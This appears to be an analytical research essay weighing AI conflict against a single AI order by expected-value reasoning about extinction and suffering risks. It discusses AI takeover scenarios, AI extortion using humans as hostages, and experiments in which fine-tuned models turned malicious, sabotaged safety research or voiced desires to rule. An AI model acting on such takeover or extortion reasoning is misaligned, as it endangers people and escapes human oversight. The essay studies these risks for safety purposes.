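To compare the two chances, let r be the probability of recovery and h the probability of a worse-than-extinction outcome. A small c or u after the letter shows whether it refers to the conflict world or the unified AI order. If everything other than recovery and the worse outcome counts as 0 for now, the conflict world is worth r_c − k × h_c, and the unified order is worth r_u − k × h_u. Conflict is better when

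r_c − k × h_c > r_u − k × h_u,

which rearranges to

r_c − r_u > k × (h_c − h_u).

The left side is the extra chance of recovery that conflict brings, and the right side is the extra chance of a worse-than-extinction outcome, multiplied by how bad that outcome is.

Suppose the conflict world gives humanity a 5% chance of recovery and a 1.2% chance of an outcome worse than extinction, while the unified order gives it 1% and 0.2%. Conflict then adds four percentage points to the chance of recovery and one point to the chance of the worse outcome. The two worlds are equally good, each worth 0.002, when the worse outcome is four times as bad as recovery is good (k = 4). The conflict world is better at k = 1 (0.038 against 0.008) and worse at k = 10 (−0.07 against −0.01).

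Anyone who would need more than an 80% chance of recovery to choose a gamble over certain extinction has a k above 4. They should prefer the unified order in this example, even though humanity is five times as likely to recover in the conflict world.

The break-even value of k is sensitive to small errors. It rises to 8 if conflict adds only half a percentage point to the chance of the worse outcome, and falls to 2 if conflict adds two points. Nobody can forecast a war between AI systems precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

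An evaluator might also think that both worlds are worse than extinction, as happens in the example when k is above 5. Such a person would still prefer the unified order to the other world.

The argument for the gamble is strongest if a unified order is certain to be worth exactly zero. Then r_u and h_u are both 0, and the condition becomes r_c > k × h_c. Someone whose k is 10 would prefer a war with a 5% chance of recovery only if the chance of a worse-than-extinction outcome were below 0.5%. So a conflict world is not automatically better, even if a unified order is worth nothing to humanity.

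Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, uses a similar calculation to ask whether people should donate to prevent extinction. He imagines a charity that tries to bring about a long, happy future but also makes a long, miserable one slightly more likely, because it might make the future long without making it happy. In his example, a donation raises the chance of the happy future by three times as much as it raises the chance of the miserable one. If we ignore the mediocre futures he also includes, donating is worthwhile as long as the miserable future is less than three times as bad as the happy one is good, so the break-even value is k = 3.

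Pettigrew assumes that the greatest pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so k is 1 and the donation easily passes the test. He also shows that a moderately risk-averse decision rule, which gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, can instead favour a painless end to humanity.

### If a unified order is the more dangerous one

The analysis so far rests on the assumption that conflict is more likely than a unified order to produce an outcome worse than extinction. But a unified order could also produce one, and h_u could be larger than h_c. In that case, the extra danger from conflict is negative, and large values of k count in favour of conflict.

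Suppose the chances of recovery are still 5% in the conflict world and 1% under the unified order, but the chances of a worse-than-extinction outcome are 0.2% and 1.2%. Conflict is now better on both counts, so it is better whatever k is. If the chances of recovery are also reversed, to 1% and 5%, conflict is better only when k is above 4, so the people who most fear outcomes below extinction should be the ones who favour rival AIs.

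| | Conflict makes a worse-than-extinction outcome more likely | Conflict makes it less likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conflict makes recovery more likely | Better if k is below the break-even value | Better for every k |
| Conflict makes recovery less likely | Worse for every k | Better if k is above the break-even value |

The probabilities alone are not enough if one world's bad outcomes are much worse than the other's. In that case each world needs its own k, and conflict is better when

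r_c − r_u > k_c × h_c − k_u × h_u.

Under the original probabilities, a worse-than-extinction outcome has a 1.2% chance in the conflict world and a 0.2% chance under the unified order. If such an outcome is worth −2 in the conflict world and −12 under the unified order, the expected loss from it is 0.024 in both, and conflict is preferable because it offers a better chance of recovery. Someone who thinks conflict is more likely to lead to an outcome worse than extinction could therefore still prefer it, if lasting cruelty under a single AI would be bad enough.

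The value of k in either world is also an average over outcomes that may differ enormously in value. For example, a 1% chance of an outcome worth −1 and a 0.2% chance of one worth −100 give the same total probability of 1.2%, but the average k is 17.5, almost all of it due to the rarer outcome.

### Outcomes between extinction and recovery

The claim that a unified order leaves humanity with nothing may also be wrong, because humans might survive under it and live tolerably well. Thompson (2025) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even an AI that gives no weight to human welfare might have reason to leave people enough to live on. In his models, the AI wants goods that humans produce and is too powerful for them to punish for stealing.

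If several such AIs compete, people can move away from one that takes too much, so each limits what it takes. A single AI has no competitors, but if it is patient it will still leave people part of what they make, because impoverished people would produce less for it to take later. An AI with no lasting interest in humanity might take whatever it could. Thompson argues that people could respond by threatening to produce only enough for themselves, so the AI would do better to pay them in advance for goods that do not exist yet. People are best off when AIs compete, worse off under a single patient AI, and worse off still under one with no lasting interest in them. According to Thompson, the worst result requires an AI that humans can neither punish nor escape and that cares little about the future.

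Thompson's models are a reason to expect rival AIs to treat humans better than a single AI would, but only if people can move between them. A war could stop people from moving, and an AI that held them hostage certainly would. His models are also a reason to doubt that a unified order would leave humans with nothing, but this depends on humans making something that the AI could not make more of with the same land and energy. Otherwise, human survival would depend on whether the AI had some other reason to spare people.

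Suppose, then, that an AI might keep humanity in benign custody, in which people live comfortably but have no say over the future. If a is the value of this outcome and m is its probability, conflict is better when

(r_c − r_u) + a × (m_c − m_u) > k × (h_c − h_u).

Any other outcome can enter the comparison in the same way, as the difference in its probability multiplied by its value.

Suppose that, in the example that broke even at k = 4, the chance of custody is 30% under the unified order and 10% in the conflict world, with extinction correspondingly less likely in each. If custody is a tenth as good as recovery, conflict loses 0.02 from the lower chance of custody, half of what it gains from the higher chance of recovery, so the break-even value of k falls from 4 to 2. If custody is a fifth as good as recovery, the loss cancels the gain, and conflict is worse for anyone who gives outcomes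 below extinction any weight. If competition instead made custody more likely in the conflict world than under the unified order, including custody would favour conflict.

The value of custody depends on whose lives the evaluator counts. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a misaligned AI that preserves humans much as humans preserve giant pandas, and classes this as an existential catastrophe because the future would have near-zero value. On that view a is close to zero, because the AI would use almost everything in the universe for things of no value. But someone who cares mainly about the people now alive might consider a safe and comfortable life under AI rule at least half as good as recovery. If a is 0.5, the lower chance of custody reduces the expected value of the conflict world by 0.1, and the better chance of recovery adds only 0.04. The gamble on conflict would then be bad even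 if no outcome worse than extinction were possible.

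## The case that a single AI order has worst cases of its own

Someone who greatly fears outcomes worse than extinction should prefer a unified order only if it is less likely than a world of AI conflict to produce them. Clifton's initial presumption in favour of a single dominant actor concerns only failures of cooperation, which a ruler without rivals avoids because it has nobody to bargain with or threaten. Such a ruler might still enjoy cruelty, or pursue a goal that causes suffering along the way.

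Even when considering only the risk of conflict, Clifton doubts that the comparison is simple and leaves open which distribution of power is least likely to lead to a catastrophic failure to cooperate. Clifton also asks how policy could concentrate or spread AI capabilities without side effects such as an arms race. An attempt to create a single order might start the conflict its supporters hoped to avoid.

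### A tyrant who never dies

A human being could rule a unified order. If one person commanded obedient AI systems that nobody could resist, all that power would serve a single set of goals, as it would under a single misaligned AI. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, consider what would happen if that person were malevolent, meaning someone with very high levels of at least some of the traits psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism.

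Althaus and Baumann argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all had such traits. Hitler, for instance, ordered a film of the executions of men who had plotted to kill him, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he had it shown over and over. People with these traits often crave power and may be good at getting it, so Althaus and Baumann think such people might be overrepresented among political and military leaders.

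In one worst case, someone like Hitler or Stalin has an AI that does what he wants and the technology to copy his mind into a computer, which makes him immortal. Foreign armies ended Hitler's rule, and Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. An immortal dictator of the whole world would have neither foreign armies nor old age to fear. He also would not need human soldiers or jailers, so nobody could weaken him by refusing to carry out his orders.

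A ruler might also cause vast suffering because he thought it was just, even if he didn't enjoy it. DiGiovanni points out that many people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. A dictator who shared this view and could keep prisoners alive indefinitely might punish them forever.

The historical evidence is suggestive at best. Althaus and Baumann are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders make the long-term future worse, and they acknowledge that political instability or extremist ideology may explain past atrocities better than malevolence does. Historians may also look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Most research on psychopaths uses prisoners, who may differ from psychopaths clever enough to hide their traits.

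Malevolent leaders are dangerous in a conflict world too. Althaus and Baumann expect them to be more willing than most people to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargains. Rivals might overthrow such a leader, but they would have to negotiate with him until then. The danger also depends on how a single order comes about. It matters a great deal to anyone deciding today whether one company or government should control the most powerful AI, but much less once a misaligned AI has nearly won, because no human would then be in command.

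### Suffering as a by-product

A ruler with no ill will could still cause suffering if doing so were an efficient way to get something else. DiGiovanni compares this to slavery. Apart from punishments, slaveholders generally did not aim to make people suffer, but they gave the suffering too little weight to stop it. A future ruler might similarly use enormous numbers of digital minds for the computational work of a civilisation spread across galaxies.

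Whether those workers would suffer depends partly on how hard it is to design capable minds that do not suffer. DiGiovanni thinks this kind of s-risk is unlikely if such minds are very easy to design, since even a slight concern for suffering would prevent it. If they are hard to design, a ruler would have to care enough to make the effort.

Research could also cause suffering. A lone ruler of Earth might run detailed simulations of evolution to learn what other civilisations exist in the universe and how to avoid dangerous encounters with them. The ruler might not relieve the simulated animals' pain, because doing so would make the results less accurate. DiGiovanni also mentions a civilisation that values wild nature and spreads it to other planets, where animals would starve and eat each other as they do on Earth, but thinks the incentives to create biological life in the far future may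 be weak.

Competition could make these by-products more or less common. An AI struggling to keep up with its rivals might be unable to improve conditions for its digital workers without falling behind, whereas an unchallenged ruler could easily improve them. But if the ruler did not care, the workers would have no outside power to appeal to. The effect of having one ruler therefore depends on whether that ruler cares at least a little about suffering.

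If "worse for humanity" means worse for humans, this would make the future worse than extinction only if the ruler used copies of human minds as workers or research subjects.

### Near misses

An AI that has no interest in minds will probably not create many of them to make them suffer. The danger is greater if developers make an AI care about minds but get some of the details wrong. DiGiovanni gives a harmless example from OpenAI, where researchers were training a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly. A bug reversed the effect, and the model learned to produce as much of that text as it could. An AI might also care about sentient beings but have a mistaken idea of happiness, and so fill the universe with miserable beings that it considers happy.

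*Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks...* (MichaelStJules, 2021) began an online debate about how likely this is. One participant, steve2152, compared building an AI to throwing a dart. In this comparison, the bullseye is a future that people want. Some other parts of the board are futures far worse than extinction, because an AI whose goals resemble human ones treats suffering as important and might pursue it by mistake. A dart that misses the board scores zero, since an AI that pursues only paperclips has no use for suffering.

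If developers would otherwise build an AI with goals far from human values, alignment work could make things worse by bringing those goals close to human values without matching them. But steve2152 expected developers to get fairly close by default, because everyone wants an AI to do roughly what they intend and the obvious methods should mostly achieve that. In that case, better alignment would reduce s-risks. MichaelStJules was not convinced, partly because an AI closer to human values might want to create many more sentient beings, some of whom could suffer. The effect also depends on how developers build the AI, and steve2152 accepted that some designs might produce an AI with almost random goals.

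The same trade-off between recovery and worse outcomes applies here. Suppose better training methods turn some misses into hits, and for every nine that land on the bullseye, one lands on a terrible part of the board. An evaluator should welcome the methods if k is below 9 and oppose them if it is above 9. Nobody knows the real ratio, though DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction.

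### Keeping an AI's goals away from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky proposes that developers avoid near misses by choosing designs that no small error could turn into an AI that pursues something worse than death. He calls this principle separation from hyperexistential risk.

Suppose designers could write down exactly what humans value as a function V, which scores every possible future, and build an AI to maximise it. Reversing one sign in that design would produce an AI that minimises V, and so creates the worst future humans can imagine. An extortionist could also use V to find the threat most likely to sway the original AI. Extortion requires a rival, but a sign error could ruin a world with only one AI.

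One apparent solution is to add a decoy to the AI's goals. Developers could make the AI believe that the worst possible event, far worse than any torture, is someone writing a particular meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper. If the sign of the AI's goals flipped, it would cover the universe with pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. An extortionist would likewise threaten to write the string.

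Yudkowsky explains that this would fail because the AI would realise that nobody would ever write the string unless its goals mentioned it, so it could prevent this by building a successor without the decoy. The developers might do better to choose an event that humans don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. The AI would then have a reason to keep the decoy, but the developers would need to set the decoy's importance carefully so that the AI didn't neglect everything else to prevent the event.

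Yudkowsky would rather avoid giving an early AI a complete description of human values. The AI would do limited tasks and cause only the kinds of effects its operators had approved. People labeling its training examples would give death and everything worse than death the same label. If an error then reversed its goals, the AI might kill everyone, but it could not identify the futures that people fear more. Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined the 2021 debate, broadly agreed that developers should not try to make an early AI learn everything humans value.

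Separation has a drawback, because an AI that cannot distinguish death from something worse cannot protect people from the worse fate. If it had to choose between a painless death and endless torment for a group of hostages, it would have no preference. This matters more for an AI that rules the world than for one that does limited tasks.

Language models raise another difficulty because they learn from human writing, which describes in great detail what people dread. Developers can hardly keep them ignorant of it, so separation would have to mean that a model knows about terrible outcomes but no small change in training could make it pursue them. Recent experiments give some idea of how small a change can turn a helpful model malicious.

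### Experiments on malicious AI characters

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks. In every example, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. After this training, the model did the same more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

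The researchers then asked the retrained model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second AI model scored each answer for harmfulness, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The retrained model gave harmful answers 20% of the time. For example, it claimed that AIs should enslave humans and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband could hire a hitman. The original model never gave harmful answers. The rate rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1, a newer model, and was close to zero in weaker models. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

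Betley and colleagues ran several checks to find out what made the model malicious. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and nor did training a model to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same flawed code did not have this effect either when users in the examples had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intention behind the code, and becomes malicious because the assistant in the examples seems to be deceiving its users.

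Even training on lists of numbers had a similar effect. The researchers told one model to be evil and had it continue number sequences, and it often produced numbers with bad associations, such as 666. They then removed the instruction and trained another model on the sequences. That model also gave harmful answers, especially when the questions were formatted like the number tasks. Sequences from a model without the instruction had almost no effect. The researchers also found emergent misalignment in a model that had never been trained to act as a helpful assistant, so assistant training cannot be the only cause.

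Other researchers have produced the effect with milder material. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists an experiment in which Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than a thousand examples of cheating at harmless tasks, such as writing poetry. GPT-4.1 then wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. In another experiment, Woodruff (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, and it gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time.

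Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that teaching Claude to cheat on programming tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. Anthropic's explanation is that Claude infers what sort of person would cheat, then takes on other traits such a person might have.

These results make it more plausible that a future AI could become malicious by accident, but they are weak evidence about how an AI ruler would behave. Even GPT-4.1 gave acceptable answers about half the time, whereas a ruler that created vast suffering would have to pursue the same goal for years. Betley and colleagues say the harmful behaviour was not directed at any goal, and acknowledge that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

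The tests also measured harmfulness in general, so dangerous medical advice counted the same as a wish to enslave humanity. The 20% rate therefore doesn't measure how often the model's answers expressed a wish for people to suffer.

Developers have some remedies. Betley and colleagues cite work in which a small amount of further training on harmless examples greatly reduced the effect. Researchers have also had some success with inoculation prompting, which means telling a model to show the bad trait during training and leaving out the instruction afterwards. The trait is then less likely to become part of the model's general character, though similar instructions can still bring it out later.

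The Center on Long-Term Risk used to focus its experiments on suffering caused by conflict. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* now also covers AIs that might want to create suffering for other reasons, such as sadism or a desire to punish. If an AI is misaligned, the Center would rather it were indifferent to humans than malicious. According to the Center's *A Case for Model Persona Research*, preventing malicious characters would probably reduce both s-risks and the risk of extinction. That is an advantage over trying to teach an AI all human values, which could make a near miss more likely.

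### Whether a human ruler would be worse

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that people should fear a human dictator at least as much as an AI one. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, but developers try to reward only good behaviour in AIs. They can also watch an AI much more closely than a society can watch its members. Davidson therefore expects the average AI to meet human moral standards better than the average person does.

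The average person or AI matters less than the kind that would seize power. Suppose one person in a hundred is sadistic, and sadists are 20 times as likely as others to take over the world if they get the chance. About 17% of successful dictators would then be sadists. Davidson thinks this kind of selection could be strong among humans.

The link between cruelty and seizing power may be weaker among AIs. Almost any AI with ambitious long-term goals would have a reason to take over, cruel or not, so a takeover would mainly show that developers had failed to make the AI obedient. If one AI in a hundred were cruel, and cruel AIs were no more likely than others to seize power, only 1% of AI rulers would be cruel.

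The experiments on emergent misalignment cast doubt on this last step. The models in those experiments developed both a desire to rule and a willingness to hurt people, after training on data that involved neither. If the two traits usually occur together, an AI that seizes power is more likely to be malicious than the average AI, just as a human dictator is more likely to be malicious than the average person.

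Davidson also expects AIs to care about things that humans understand, which he sees as a reason for hope. In terms of the dartboard, however, their goals would then land on the board, where both the best and the worst outcomes are. He acknowledges that people know much less about the values of future AIs than about those of humans, so the AIs that take over might be worse.

Davidson raises other doubts about his own conclusion. Dictators often hurt people to stay in power, and a dictator who could never lose power would have less reason to. Future AIs may get most of their training from automated tasks that reward productivity, and relatively little from training in kindness. Davidson fears that such AIs would waste much of the future, but a wasted future would have a value near zero, while sadism would make it negative.

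A person could agree that a human dictator is more likely than an AI to be a sadist and still prefer the human. Most people value happiness, love and friendship, and a dictator who shared those values might give humanity a fairly good life. Human rule could therefore offer both a better chance of a good future and a greater risk of a terrible one, so the choice would again depend on k.

### Whether many AIs would be safer

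Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a world of many AIs because a large population would almost certainly include some that are friendly to humans. The same reasoning applies to cruel ones. If each AI independently has a 1% chance of being cruel, a population of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one cruel AI, compared with 1% for a lone ruler.

A cruel AI that shared the world with 99 others would have much less power than one that ruled alone. If one in ten of the AIs were friendly, they could join forces against it or pay the indifferent ones to help. This is the strongest point for a divided world, because the victims of a single cruel ruler would have no such allies. But the cruel AI could extort its friendly rivals, and if defence were much easier than attack, nobody could stop it from tormenting digital minds on its own computers.

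A divided world also has to last if it is to protect anyone, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give reasons to doubt that it would. In their model, the first powerful AI wants to disable every possible rival as soon as it can. It ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how far the second AI's development is behind the first's. Suppose the first AI needs 6 days to prepare its attack, and the second is 60 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare a defence. The attack comes on day 6, long before the second AI is ready on day 63. If the lag were only 15 days and an attack took 30 days to prepare, the second AI would be ready on day 18 and would survive.

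Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that attacks will take less time than both defences and the lag. Either condition is enough to leave a single AI in control, so they want policy to make a divided world more likely. Their model is deliberately simple, and it assumes that the leading AI will attack, although it might prefer to make a deal. But if the model is roughly right, a world with several AIs could soon be left with only one.

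### When a war ends with a ruler

A war between AI systems can end with one of them in control. The survivors would then face all the dangers of a single ruler, in addition to what they had already suffered.

Let w be the probability that the war itself leads to an outcome worse than extinction. If it does not, let v be the probability that a single victor emerges, and s the probability that the victor's rule then leads to such an outcome. If peace among several AIs carries no such risk, the total for the conflict world is

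h_c = w + (1 − w) × v × s.

Suppose a unified order that arises without a war has a 1% chance of an outcome worse than extinction, and a victor's rule would be equally dangerous. If w is 0.5% and v is 80%, the total for the conflict world is about 1.3%. The war adds 0.5 percentage points of risk but reduces the risk from a single ruler by only about 0.2 points. With the other figures unchanged, the conflict world is less likely to have an outcome worse than extinction only if w is under about 0.2%.

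A victor might be more dangerous than a ruler who never had to fight. War could favour AIs that make ruthless threats and carry them out, and the winner might want revenge on whoever had helped the losing side. If s rises to 2%, the conflict world is more dangerous even if w is zero, because 80% of 2% is 1.6%, which is more than 1%.

A war could also prevent a cruel AI from taking control, which would make s lower than the risk from the order the war interrupted. This is most likely if people have reason to think that the leading AI is malicious and its challenger merely indifferent. Without such evidence, they would be exchanging one unknown ruler for another and adding the risks of war.

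The rivals might also merge their goals in a peace settlement. A coalition with even one friendly member would have some reason to protect humans, whereas a lone indifferent victor would have none. But a cruel member could demand victims as its share, and an indifferent majority might agree if doing so barely interfered with their own goals.

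## Whether humans would be the ones threatened

Kidnappers take a rich man's own child, rather than one he doesn't care about, because he will pay to get his own child back. Similarly, an AI that is indifferent to people will give up nothing to protect them, so a rival cannot pressure it by hurting them. In the condition q × H > D, H measures harm by the target's own values. If the target places no value on human lives, hurting humans adds nothing to H, and the threat fails even if the demand is tiny.

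The main objection to applying the threat argument to misaligned AIs is that humans might not be the ones threatened. People fear such AIs largely because they might not care about humans, and DiGiovanni points out that most of the goals an agent could have are indifferent to suffering. AIs with these goals might destroy humanity, but they would have no reason to torment it in order to influence each other.

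The objection is correct when all the AIs are indifferent to humans and humans have nothing the AIs want. It doesn't cover a war in which one side cares about people or people still control something the AIs need.

### Two indifferent AIs

If one AI wants to make paperclips and its rival wants to calculate digits of pi, each could threaten to wreck the other's factories or computers. Neither would gain leverage over the other by threatening to harm people, who would matter to both only as obstacles or raw materials.

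People could still die. Nate Soares explains in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a completely indifferent AI would have reasons to kill everyone even if it had no rivals. It could burn plants and animals for energy, or capture so much sunlight that the Earth froze. It might also kill humans because, having built one superintelligence, they could build another that could compete with it.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that an AI would gain very little by killing humans. He guesses that doing so would increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, and that keeping the Earth habitable would slow its growth by about a month. An AI that cared about humans even slightly might therefore spare them.

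An AI with no rivals would lose little from a month's delay, but an AI at war that falls a few days behind a rival might lose a large share of everything it could have owned. Christiano thinks war between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, and suspects that he and Christiano disagree about how easily a single AI could gain a decisive advantage.

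A war between indifferent AIs is therefore likely to end in extinction and very unlikely to end in anything worse for humans. The case for gambling on conflict is strongest for this kind of war. If a unified order is worth nothing, even a small chance that the AIs cripple each other and leave survivors who can rebuild makes war preferable, almost regardless of k.

But if Christiano is right, an AI without rivals might keep humans in benign custody. War would make this less likely, so it would have to raise the chance of recovery enough to compensate.

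### One AI that cares about people

If one AI cares about humans, a rival AI has a reason to threaten them. Yudkowsky has warned that an extortionist could choose its threat based on the human values of the AI it is targeting.

The caring AI could also try to trade for people's safety. Suppose its rival would lose 1 unit of resources by sparing a city, and the caring AI would give up to 1,000 to save the inhabitants. Any amount in between leaves both AIs better off. This is an ordinary trade if the rival would otherwise have destroyed the city for its materials. But if the caring AI would give up to 10,000 to save the same people from endless torment, the rival could try to demand more by threatening to torment them, which it would never have considered if nobody had cared about them.

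How useful humans are as hostages depends on how much the threatened AI cares about them. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more than that on many goals, such as helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in. An AI with a similarly slight concern for humans might spare them if that took almost no resources. But it would not give up much to rescue them, so a rival would do better to threaten its factories.

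The risk to humans also depends on how an AI cares about them. One comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that an AI shaped by human culture might respect the boundaries of existing people and animals without wanting to create more of them. If its only rule was to leave people alone, it could ignore what a rival did to them. The comment doesn't discuss threats, but it seems to follow that such an AI could spare humanity without giving rivals a reason to take people hostage. It also wouldn't rescue them. An AI that wanted people to do well, and cared about harm to them from any source, would protect them better but would be easier to extort.

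Humans would probably survive, and might recover, if the caring AI won or made a deal, but they would probably die if the indifferent AI won quickly. An outcome worse than extinction is most likely if neither AI can win and the indifferent AI has hostages that its opponent cannot reach. The hostages might be digital people it has created, if the caring AI cares about them too.

### AIs that serve different people

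If two AIs were loyal to different countries, each could threaten the other country's people, and its opponent would have to take the threat seriously. Nuclear-armed states have relied on similar threats for decades, but they threaten to kill people, not to keep them alive in torment, and the threat of mass death is frightening enough for most demands.

The most likely results are therefore survival and mass death, unless one side makes an extreme demand or is hard to believe. Each side can also retaliate against the other's people, which discourages threats but increases the number of victims if deterrence fails.

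A leader might also want to hurt people for reasons unrelated to bargaining. An obedient AI would let a leader who hated another nation torment its people even with nothing to gain. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *The AGI alignment tradeoff* that an AI aligned with human goals creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans, although they think some ways of aligning AI could in principle avoid increasing this risk.

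### People with something to withhold

AIs that still need human help might coerce people directly. The AIs' indifference to humans would not protect people then, because the people being threatened care about themselves and each other. Christiano thinks weak AIs might kill many people during a takeover, for instance by carrying out threats meant to make humans back down.

Threats against humans could be worse with two AIs than with one. Suppose an engineer runs a power station that supplies one AI's computers. That AI threatens to hurt her family if she shuts the station down, and its rival threatens to hurt them if she doesn't. With only one AI, she could protect her family by obeying it, but with two, she has to defy one of them. But the AIs might instead compete for her help by offering rewards, which could leave her better off than under a single AI.

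Most people would probably survive while the AIs still needed human help, though some might suffer terribly. After that, people's fate would depend on whether any of the AIs cared about them.

### Other beings in humans' place

An AI might care about non-human minds, such as copies of itself or digital creatures it has made. Its rival would then threaten those minds. Humans would probably die, as in a war between indifferent AIs, so the outcome could be worse than extinction only on the cosmic reading.

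An AI's workers might also suffer as a by-product of the fighting. Brian Tomasik suggests in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* that a robot with its sense of pain switched off might still find its destruction distressing, because it could no longer help the AI achieve its goals. If he is right, even a war between AIs that cared only about paperclips and pi might cause suffering, though neither AI would be using it to put pressure on the other.

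An AI that cared about all sentient beings would presumably care about humans too. But a rival threatening it would tend to choose the victims that took the fewest resources to create and hold. If those were simple digital minds, humans might not be taken hostage, even though the AI valued them.

### Why the best and worst outcomes may become likelier together

A powerful AI that cares about people is one of humanity's main routes to recovery, but its concern for people also makes them useful as hostages. The chances of recovery and of an outcome worse than extinction may therefore rise together. This is an inference from the cases above, although Yudkowsky's warning about extortion covers the hostage risk.

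Suppose the chance of recovery is 20% and the chance of an outcome worse than extinction is 5% if at least one powerful AI in a conflict world cares about humans. If none does, assume for simplicity that both chances are zero. The table shows what happens as a caring AI becomes more likely.

| Chance that a powerful AI cares | Recovery | Worse than extinction | Value if k = 1 | Value if k = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
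| 10% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.015 | −0.03 |
| 25% | 5% | 1.25% | 0.0375 | −0.075 |
| 50% | 10% | 2.5% | 0.075 | −0.15 |

In every row, the conflict world is better than extinction if k is below 4 and worse if k is above 4. A higher chance of having a friendly AI makes the difference between the two larger but doesn't change which is better.

Someone who favours the gamble therefore can't count on a friendly AI to save humanity and also dismiss threats to humans because AIs are indifferent. If every AI is indifferent, humanity's recovery has to depend on something else, such as the AIs destroying each other. Likewise, someone who fears the worst outcomes and thinks a caring AI is likely enough to make hostage-taking a serious danger should also count the chance that it rescues people.

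The link is imperfect. AIs could coerce people directly even if none of them cared about humans, and an AI that left people alone might allow them to recover without making them useful as hostages. The 20% and 5% figures could also change. If a friendly AI is much stronger than its rivals, for instance, recovery becomes more likely and a long hostage crisis less likely.

### When obedient AIs fight anyway

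An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its overseers want. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni ask whether intent alignment is enough to prevent conflict between very capable AIs. They focus on unendorsed conflict, which results from decisions that none of the humans behind the AIs would approve of after proper reflection. They leave out wars that leaders clearly want, because better AI design would not change the leaders' motives.

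One argument is that intent-aligned AIs could still get into a conflict their overseers would not endorse. For that to happen, an AI would have to be bad at cooperating or misunderstand what its overseers want, and consulting them would have to fail to prevent the mistake.

For example, suppose a rival demands a concession that an AI's overseers would rate as a loss of 10, and has a 50% chance of carrying out its threat if they refuse. The overseers would rate the threatened harm at 40, so their expected loss from refusing is 20 and they would rather concede. But their AI estimates that they would rate the harm at only 15, so it calculates an expected loss of 7.5 and refuses. The AI is trying to do what its overseers want, but it has exposed them to a risk they would have conceded to avoid.

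An AI should normally check with its overseers before making such a decision. But a catastrophe might have left them unable to intervene, or the AI might have distorted their judgement without meaning to. Developers might also have committed to a design that prevented the AI from making believable promises or safely revealing private information.

One objection is that people could leave these problems to intent-aligned AI assistants, which might solve them much faster. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni take this seriously and recommend working out how to use such assistants to reduce conflict, such as by writing a manual for overseers on how to train AIs to avoid failures of cooperation. The assistants would be of little use if they made a binding commitment before anyone had thought it through.

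Clifton and his co-authors also argue that developers may be able to make conflict less dangerous without achieving intent alignment. In one of their examples, developers train several AIs to guard vaults and keep the one that scores highest, a kind of contest that can produce spite. The developers could stop rewarding the AIs for beating each other, even if they couldn't stop the AIs from lying about what was in the vaults.

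Developers might therefore fail to make an AI obedient but still make it less spiteful. They would need to do this early, before the AI learned to behave well just to get through training. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni admit that a misaligned AI's behaviour in a conflict would be hard to steer, so they expect broad changes, such as reducing spite, to work better than detailed lessons in bargaining. They think such changes might prevent some outcomes worse than extinction. But they assume, without arguing for it, that catastrophic conflict is likely and harmful enough to be worth preventing.

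### Whether partial alignment is the most exposed condition

An AI that cares about people but handles threats badly could be worse for them than one that doesn't care at all. Tomasik similarly suggests that the danger may be greatest in a near miss, when an AI's goals are close to human values but humans can no longer correct it. He is writing about accidents, but threats might follow the same pattern.

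Partial alignment could be more dangerous for humans than either indifference or full alignment. Suppose rivals threaten humans in 20% of their conflicts with a partly aligned AI and carry out a tenth of those threats. The chance that a conflict leads to a threat against humans being carried out is then 2%. If the AI is indifferent to humans, the chance is zero, because rivals have no reason to threaten them. If a fully aligned AI resists threats so well that rivals threaten humans in only 5% of conflicts, and they still carry out a tenth of those threats, the chance is 0.5%.

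There are good reasons to expect a well-aligned AI to resist threats better. It would try to protect potential hostages before anyone captured them. It could ask its overseers how to respond to a threat, and they could change its policy as they learned more. If rivals expected it to refuse to give in, many would not bother to threaten it.

But good values alone don't give an AI the skill of resisting threats, which an indifferent AI would also need to protect its factories. A well-aligned AI would also find it harder to refuse, because it would care more about what happened to the hostages. If rivals thought this made it more likely to give in, they might threaten humans in 40% of conflicts. If they still carried out a tenth of those threats, a threat against humans would be carried out in 4% of conflicts, twice the rate for the partly aligned AI. Humans would then be most exposed to threats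 under a fully aligned AI, though they would also have the best hope of recovery.

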